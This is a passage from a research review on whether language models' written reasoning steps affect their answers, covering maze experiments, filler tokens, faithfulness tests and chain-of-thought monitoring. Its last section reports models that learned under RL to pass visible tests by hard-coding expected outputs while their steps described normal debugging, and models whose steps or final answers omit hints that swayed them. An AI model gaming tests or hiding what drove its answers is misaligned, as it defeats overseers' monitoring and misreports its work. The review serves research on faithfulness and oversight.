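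Training on correct traces may hurt performance because such traces are hard to write. Over the five kinds of maze, 31% of the random-wall model's traces contained a malformed line, compared with 4% for its counterpart trained on swapped traces. Models trained on correct traces often kept writing until they reached the 32,000-token limit. They had to complete a long search without error, whereas a model trained on swapped traces only had to write something that looked like a search and then find the path in some other way. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to solve mazes without meaningful steps, but not that a model trained on meaningful steps ignores them.

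In a smaller experiment with 50,000 loopless mazes, mixing the two kinds of trace gave lower accuracy than using either alone. Accuracy was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% when half were, and 60.0% when three quarters were. The team infers that consistency matters more than meaning. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on a mixture doesn't learn to consistently rely on the trace or consistently ignore it.

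The benefit of swapped traces disappeared in a model already pretrained on language. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 loopless mazes, with the A* steps written out in English sentences. After training on paths alone, it found 99.7% of the paths in new mazes of the same kind, so traces had almost no room to help. On mazes with long corridors, it scored 78.2% after training on paths alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. On caves, both kinds of trace lowered its score, from 61.5% to 53.4% with correct traces and to 38.1% with swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main finding, but they are closer to the opposite, since correct traces beat swapped ones on both long corridors and caves.

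Swapped traces helped in mazes but not on long iGSM problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because a new kind of maze has a different layout on the same grid, while a longer iGSM problem requires more calculations, each depending on the one before.

### Reinforcement learning and the length of traces

RL made the paths more accurate without making the traces more valid. After RL on another 10,000 loopless mazes, accuracy on such mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces and from 83.3% to 99.5% for the model trained on swapped traces. When the first model's path was correct, its trace was valid about as often as before, and the second model still produced no valid traces.

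After RL, the accuracy of the random-wall model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct paths with valid traces fell only from 46% to 39% of all mazes, so most of the drop in that share came from new successes with invalid traces. The most common fault after RL was closing a cell that was not on the open list. The model may have learned to skip lines it didn't need, in which case the checker would reject a trace that still recorded much of a real search.

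Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether a longer trace is a sign that a model is working harder on a harder problem, as some researchers assume. They measured a maze's difficulty by the length of the real A* trace. On familiar loopless mazes, the model's traces got longer as difficulty increased, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On random-wall mazes, which this model had never seen, the correlation was 0.02.

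*Performative Thinking?* (2025), a companion paper, tested the same model on 100 grids with the start and goal in open space. A person would find these trivial, but the model solved only five and often ran out of room while writing its trace. A long trace can therefore mean that a problem is unfamiliar rather than hard. The same evidence shows that trace length tracks difficulty well on familiar problems, as it would if the model had learned to imitate A*.

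### Right and wrong steps in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar test on pretrained models in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. One of their question sets, CoTemp QA, is about events that happened at the same time. A typical question lists one man's jobs and asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace gives the question type ("during") and the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives the wrong type and an irrelevant job, but the training example still ends with the right answer.

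They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on each kind of trace and on answers alone. The other two question sets were MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reasoning exercises).

| Model and test | Answers only | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
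| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect steps beat correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, one of them by about three questions out of 376. But correct steps clearly beat answers alone in only one comparison. Models could usually answer these questions without writing any steps, so we can learn little from the experiment about problems where the steps are needed.

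The results of Bhambri and colleagues do show that a correct answer is poor evidence of a correct trace. After training on correct steps, the small Llama model answered 94% of the bAbI questions correctly, but got both the answer and the trace right on only 23%. For models trained on incorrect steps, Bhambri and colleagues found no statistically significant link between correct traces and correct answers, and concluded that the two were independent. Failing to detect a link doesn't establish independence, especially as one of the two results was close to the significance threshold.

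The team also asked 100 people to rate traces on a five-point scale. Each person saw five examples of one type. The short, correct, rule-based traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9 on measures such as ease of following the steps. DeepSeek-R1's long traces scored between 3.3 and 3.5, and readers found them far more mentally demanding. Yet most of the models answered most accurately after training on R1's traces and least accurately after training on the rule-based ones.

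Developers therefore can't assume that the best traces for training are also the best explanations for users. A companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), goes further and concludes that the most helpful traces need not have semantic structure. That doesn't follow, because R1's traces are tiring to read but are still about the question. They are also much longer than the two-sentence traces, and may help because they contain more information.

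### Why meaningless steps might help

A language model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more computation, regardless of their content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) demonstrated this with a 34-million-parameter model trained from scratch. The model had to decide whether a list contained three numbers whose digits in each position sum to a multiple of 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The model reached 100% accuracy when it wrote a row of dots before answering, but did badly on the harder lists when it answered immediately.

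Dots work for this problem because the model can check a different pair of numbers at each dot, at the same time. In theory, dots can't replace a long chain in which each step needs the previous result. The model learned to use the dots only when its training data included worked solutions that handled each pair separately.

Some much larger models can use such filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. The accuracy of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones, so the benefit doesn't depend only on the number of tokens. A 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained nothing on the addition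 questions.

Steps in a consistent form might instead help a model learn during training, even if it doesn't use their content when it answers. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, planted errors in GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying where the problem calls for division. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter base model, on these solutions and then ran reinforcement learning (RL) on the original problems. Before RL, accuracy (the share of problems solved in two attempts) was 43.6% with clean solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution contained an error. After RL, it was about 60% in both cases.

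After training on just eight three-line sums with wrong totals, such as 655 + 115 = 26, the model reached 69.3% with RL, compared with 35.0% for RL alone. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model gets the form of a solution from SFT and the reasoning from RL. But their grader accepted answers only in an exact format, so some of the gap must come from learning that format. Eight sums with correct totals led to only 60.9%. There is no obvious reason wrong totals would work better, so differences of this size may be noise. Training on the wrong steps also did considerable harm to the model, which RL then repaired.

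A third possibility is that the tokens carry intermediate results in a form that people can't read. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a model's written steps are best understood as a way to pass the state of a calculation from one token to the next, not as English sentences.

The dots are the same for every problem, so their text can't carry information about a particular one, but the model's activations at the dots can. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add two facts and found the first fact in the activations at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. They then copied the activations at the dots from one problem into another. In the single-fact problems, the first problem's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and it became the model's answer 13% of the time. The model therefore used the dots both to do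 extra computation and to hold hidden results that affected its answer.

For the swapped maze traces, the explanations predict different results:

| Source of the benefit | Train on dots instead of traces | Before the answer, replace the trace with a random one of similar length | Make the model answer with no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Dots help too, if the work can run in parallel | Little change | Accuracy falls |
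| Effect on training | Dots help only if they have the same effect on learning | Little change | Much of the benefit remains |
| Information in the wording | Dots don't help | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

The maze experiments included none of these tests. Before RL, the least likely explanation is that the wording carries information, because the team had assigned the traces at random, so the training data would not have taught the model to put information in them. The last test would be hard to interpret, since a model that has always written a trace may fail just because the format is unfamiliar.

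### Should anyone call it thinking?

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" misleads users and researchers. A model may write "aha" because people write it in the training data, not because it has had an insight. In another study by the group, people who saw a model's trace were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also warns that a term like "chain of thought" affects how much users trust a system and what they believe it can do.

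The group claims only that the written steps need not mean anything, and that any readable meaning may be a by-product of the training data. They recommend checking the answer instead of judging it by the steps. They speculate that the steps help because a model learns to add whatever text makes a right answer more likely. This account is compatible with all three explanations above, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

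Small models trained on formal notation may not represent large models trained on natural language. A maze model learns about the symbols in its trace only from what A* does with them, while a pretrained model has already learned how sentences about a problem relate to its answer. The results for Qwen3-8B support this objection, as do two earlier fine-tuning experiments. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell below its starting accuracy after training on steps from other problems, and mismatched solutions were among the least useful in ten-example tuning. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the first of these experiments as support for their view because replacing many of the digits did little harm, but its results for swapped steps count against them.

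Large models don't always need everything they write, though. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of a model's steps barely affected its performance. This could mean the steps don't matter, or only that many of them are repetitive. The filler experiments are stronger evidence, because they show that models with hundreds of billions of parameters can do some calculations while processing meaningless text.

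These results justify the group's warning against treating a plausible trace as proof of how a model found its answer. They don't show that the content of the steps is generally irrelevant, particularly on problems too long to solve without written steps. Puduppully's team, which includes Kambhampati, also says researchers must test directly whether leading models' traces remain reliable on unfamiliar problems.

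## Does fine-tuning make a model's explanations less faithful?

A student model could learn from its training solutions how to write a textbook derivation, and separately learn a shortcut that goes straight from the problem to the answer. Its written steps would be valid but unfaithful, and readers couldn't detect the shortcut from them. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures of language models to objectives that score each response on its own. These objectives, including the SFT loss, don't measure whether a model's account of its method matches what it does on related problems.

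In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a mismatch of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced the model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The model had probably learned the explanation from people's descriptions of addition, and the calculation from predicting the results of sums.

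Both methods are sound, so this wasn't a harmful shortcut. The model also answered first and explained afterwards. Steps written before an answer can influence it, because the model takes them as input when it generates the answer, but researchers have to test whether they do.

### How to test whether the steps matter

The simplest test cuts the reasoning steps short and makes the model answer immediately. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a 16-year-old who has hurt her wrist in a fall. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote four steps, the first of which only restated her symptoms, and recommended a cast and repeat X-rays in two weeks. When the researchers removed the last three steps, the model gave the same recommendation, so it did not need them. But unnecessary steps can still give the real reasons for an answer, as when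 a doctor recognises an injury at once and explains the treatment afterwards.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that designed iGSM) inserts errors instead, such as changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32" in one solution. If the model uses this line, it should become less confident in the right answer. If its confidence stays the same, it may have ignored the line or, as with the altered bagel solution, silently corrected it.

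*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong option was correct. If a model switches to that option and its steps never mention the professor, the steps leave out something that changed the answer. The other two tests can miss this, because steps can affect an answer and still omit the hint. But a hint test detects only influences that researchers plant, so it would not reveal a shortcut the model learned from its training data, such as a rule based on keywords.

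*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines more exactly what faithfulness requires. Information should pass from the problem *P* to the steps *C* to the answer *A*, with no direct route from *P* to *A*.

| Requirement | Definition | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $H(A \mid C)$ is low: the steps leave little uncertainty about the answer | The steps only restate the problem |
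| Completeness | $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to 0: given the steps, the problem reveals almost nothing more about the answer | A hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the steps |
| Necessity | Changing the steps changes the answer | The model had the answer before it wrote any steps |

Cutting steps from a model's explanation or inserting errors into it tests whether the answer depends on the explanation. Adding hints to the prompt tests whether the explanation mentions what influenced the answer, so a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

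The tests don't always agree with human readers either. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several of the tests with people's labels for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test that cuts the steps short agreed with the labels 72% of the time on algebra problems, but only 35% to 46% of the time on logic, general-knowledge and biology questions, which is about as often as random guessing. The test that inserts mistakes also agreed 72% of the time on algebra, and 46% to 58% of the time on the other subjects.

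Shen's team built a detector that traces which of the model's internal features contributed to the most informative words in each sentence. It then compares this pattern of connections with one based on the model's representation of the written sentences, and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness. The detector agreed with the labels 69% to 78% of the time. However, it had been trained on such labels, while the older tests had not, and it transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects. The people who wrote the labels could read the steps but not see the computation, so even perfect agreement would not prove that a detector measures faithfulness.

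### Training on answers alone

Lobo's team made the most direct before-and-after comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three existing datasets: MedQA (medical exam questions), CosmosQA (questions about everyday situations) and GSM8K. They cut off each model's reasoning steps a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and counted how often its answer matched the one it gave after completing them all. A higher match rate means that the steps had less influence on the answer.

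After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, the Llama model's match rate generally rose. Replacing the later steps with dots gave a similar result. The two GPT models changed little. GPT-4's steps on non-mathematical questions had little influence even before the extra training, so the training could not reduce it much.

These results concern fine-tuning in general, not synthetic data. The MedQA and CosmosQA training sets contained answers without reasoning steps, whereas developers who use synthetic mathematics data train on both. A model trained to answer immediately is likely to depend less on its reasoning steps.

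The steps themselves also got worse. After training on CosmosQA, the Llama model answered a question about a painful eye in ten steps, nearly all of which repeated that the patient had pain or blurry vision and needed immediate attention. In a GSM8K problem about a wheat trader, a fine-tuned version left out the transport costs and then repeatedly wrote that the trader "must have sold 29 bags". Cutting such steps short has little effect on the answer because they contain little reasoning. They are unfaithful in the sense that they don't lead to the answer, but the model has not learned to give a convincing false explanation.

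The Llama model trained on GSM8K, which includes human-written steps, stayed more faithful than the models trained only on answers. The steps may be the reason, but the GSM8K training was also much gentler, with fewer examples and a learning rate one-twentieth of that used for MedQA and half of that used for CosmosQA.

### Training on worked solutions

SFT on step-by-step solutions can have the opposite effect. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compares RL alone with RL after a little SFT on expert solutions. One of its scores measures how much the steps affect the answer. Without SFT, this score fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during RL. With SFT on 64 or 512 expert solutions first, it was around 0.4 at the end of RL.

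A second score measures whether a separate verifier can confirm the answer from the steps alone. It ended below 0.1 without SFT and at about 0.75 with SFT on 512 solutions. On a puzzle about manipulating a matrix, the model with SFT wrote out each intermediate matrix instead of just restating the task. These results don't conflict with Lobo's, because SFT on bare answers trains a model to answer without relying on steps, while SFT on informative steps trains it to write steps it can use.

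*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies synthetic data directly, but covers only one aspect of faithfulness, which is whether the confidence a model expresses matches its actual confidence. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, a set of two million long solutions to mathematics and science problems written by DeepSeek-R1. The paper concludes that such training degrades this kind of faithfulness. But in one case it describes, training made a model sound more confident while lowering the probabilities it gave to its own words, which brought its expressed and actual confidence closer together. Neither result shows whether the reasoning steps a model writes produce its answer.

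Jia's team also gave two models graduate-level science questions with a hint and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. This comparison doesn't show that synthetic data caused the lower rate, because both models were trained on it. DeepSeek made its model by SFT on R1's solutions, and Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B partly on the outputs of larger models. The two also differ in size and in their base models.

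Young's study covers a wider range, with 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 685 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the share of solutions that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young concludes that training method and model family predict this rate better than size does.

The evidence for an effect of training method is weak, because Young did not test any model before and after a particular kind of training. By Young's labels, the four models whose training included SFT averaged 65% and the other eight averaged 70%, but the two groups overlapped a lot.

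The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, one method searched the steps for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed unclear cases to three language models. It found an acknowledgement in 97% of the solutions the hint had swayed. The figure was 54% when a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided every case by whether the solution depended on the hint. An earlier Anthropic study put DeepSeek-R1's overall rate at 39%, while Young put it at 75%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference.

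### When a model needs its steps

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when they can't do a task without writing out steps. At least some of the real computation then has to appear in the text. If a model can find the answer without writing anything, its text can simply imitate the solutions it was trained on.

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) studies a task of the first kind. The model has to track four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin then replaces one written arrangement with a wrong one. Suppose the boxes hold B, A, C, D, and Xin changes this to C, A, B, D. If the next instruction is to swap the last two boxes, a model that relies on its written steps will write C, A, D, B, while a model that has kept track in some other way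 will write B, A, D, C.

Without written steps, the models that could do the task at all averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as random guessing (4.2%). With written steps, the 14B Qwen3 model solved 99.7% of the 24-swap problems. Xin also compared base models with the versions Alibaba had trained further. The last two columns count only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the altered step.

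| Qwen3 model | Own steps right: base | Own steps right: tuned | Followed the altered step: base | Followed the altered step: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 21.6% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| 1.7B | 53.3% | 93.4% | 58.3% | 86.1% |
| 4B | 96.6% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| 8B | 97.9% | 88.8% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| 14B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

The extra training barely changed how often models of 4B and larger followed the altered step. At 1.7B it made a large difference, but it also made the model much better at the task. Alibaba's training included far more than SFT, so this result also concerns fine-tuning in general.

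The task also leaves little room for a shortcut. The easiest way to continue is to apply the next swap to the last arrangement written, and the models had no other way to solve the longer problems. Xin's results therefore show that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make models ignore steps they depend on, but the results don't cover problems that also offer a shortcut, as many grade-school problems do.

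Larger models relied on their written steps more in this experiment, whereas Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that larger models relied on them less on many tasks. These findings are compatible because a larger model can answer more ordinary questions without writing steps first, but no model Xin tested could handle four swaps that way.

A model can depend on text it writes even when a person can't understand that text. Some iGSM models wrote unreadable blocks of text and then used values that the blocks had apparently stored.

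Within a single solution, some steps matter more than others. Ye and Wong's team measured this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B. They inserted an error at one step, deleted everything after it, and calculated:

$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

Here *m* is the margin by which the model rates the right answer above the best wrong one. If the error reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If the margin grows, the score is negative.

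On GSM8K, the average scores were 96.7 for Llama, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61.5 for Gemma, so the steps strongly affected the answers. On a set of logic problems, Gemma was right 99% of the time but scored −52.5, meaning that errors in its steps made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma had the answer before writing the steps. The score may also be negative because the errors they inserted changed "every" to "no", which might push a model towards "False" when that is the right answer. But Llama and DeepSeek-Coder both had positive scores on these problems.

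The paper's main claim is that the influence of the steps peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a solution and that the rest adds little. But in its results, the peak came anywhere from 63% to 100% of the way through. On the logic problems, it came at the last step for two of the three models. The design also makes the peak hard to interpret, as the team acknowledges. An error may have little effect because the model ignores that step or because the earlier steps were already enough.

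### Training for faithfulness

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to use synthetic data to make models more faithful. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 write solutions to training questions, scored each solution by cutting it short at different points, and fine-tuned the models on selected solutions. The score is the area above a curve:

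$$F = 1 - \int_0^1 p(s)\, ds$$

Here *s* is the share of the steps the model is shown, and *p*(*s*) is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer. A model that gives that answer a probability of 0.9 throughout scores 0.1, while one whose probability rises steadily from 0 to 1 scores 0.5.

The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy, followed by its faithfulness score. The margins of error are about five percentage points for accuracy and 0.03 for the score.

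| Training data | Algebra | Logic | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 0.64 | 47%, 0.40 | 64%, 0.30 |
| Answers only | 60%, 0.65 | 38%, 0.38 | 83%, 0.35 |
| All its own solutions | 57%, 0.62 | 46%, 0.49 | 65%, 0.29 |
| Its most faithful solutions | 58%, 0.64 | 45%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.35 |

On logic questions, training on the most faithful solutions raised the score from 0.40 to 0.51. Training on all the model's own solutions raised it to 0.49, so selecting for faithfulness added only 0.02. On algebra, the score didn't change. Training on answers alone did not clearly lower any of the three scores, which is consistent with the small effect that Lobo's team found in GPT-3.5.

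The Llama model became more faithful on the questions about misconceptions, but its accuracy fell by about 20%, which Ley and colleagues describe as a trade-off. Some of this trade-off may come from how faithfulness is scored, because a model that becomes less sure of its initial answers gets a higher score even if its reasoning steps are no better.

Training a model to do well on a particular test can also have side effects. *LIFT* (2025) fine-tunes models on solutions in which one step has been disrupted. It samples the continuations with extra randomness, to make the model more likely to follow a new direction than to recover its original answer. A model trained this way might do better on the error test but become worse at correcting its own mistakes. A gain on one test may not carry over to others. To check, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought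 Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses DPO to train towards one measure at a time and then scores the models on the rest.

Jia's team kept the training data and rewards the same but changed how the model learns from them. In ordinary RL, every part of the text contributes to the change in the model's parameters. In their most reliable variant, CoT Gradient, only the written steps contribute directly. Another variant stops the answer from drawing on the problem while the model is learning, so the model has to predict the answer from the steps.

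They first trained a 1B Gemma 3 model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to follow the hint but rarely mentioned it. With the modified methods, it mentioned the hint much more often, and with CoT Gradient it was also more accurate when the hint was wrong.

The count of mentions is a weak measure because it includes any solution containing the hinted number, and when the hint is right, a model that works out the answer properly will write that number too. For better evidence, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they changed the hinted number either in the problem or in the steps, and measured which change affected the answer more. After ordinary RL, the number in the problem increasingly had the larger effect. After CoT Gradient, the number in the steps mattered about as much or more.

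The benefit also extended to hints the model had not seen in training. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems and then tested it with wrong hints. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary RL were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. But as ordinary RL continued, solutions that followed a wrong hint mentioned it less and less often. With CoT Gradient, the hinted number appeared in about 90% of such solutions. Jia and colleagues tested these methods only in RL, so it is unclear whether they would help in SFT on synthetic solutions.

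### Using the steps to monitor a model

Faithful steps are useful for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the steps to look for misbehaviour. The steps need to reveal the misbehaviour, but they don't need to be a complete record of the computation. Ordinary RL can stop them from revealing it. Young reports that in the earlier Anthropic study, when RL increased a model's use of hints to earn rewards, the model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

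Jia's team created a similar situation with Gemma 3 models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. They asked the models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests they could see. The models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. The 4B model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary RL, the steps it gave described normal debugging and almost never included the table.

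CoT Gradient and two of the other methods made the table appear in the steps much more often, but they didn't stop the cheating. In the published examples, the steps still describe the table as a "corrected version" of the program. A monitor would catch the cheating if it read the code, but might miss it if it relied on the model's description.

Which text the monitor sees also matters. Reasoning models write a series of steps and then a shorter answer for the user. Young searched both texts for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the final answer is a summary, which leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, people who see only the final answer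 will usually not learn that a hint changed it.
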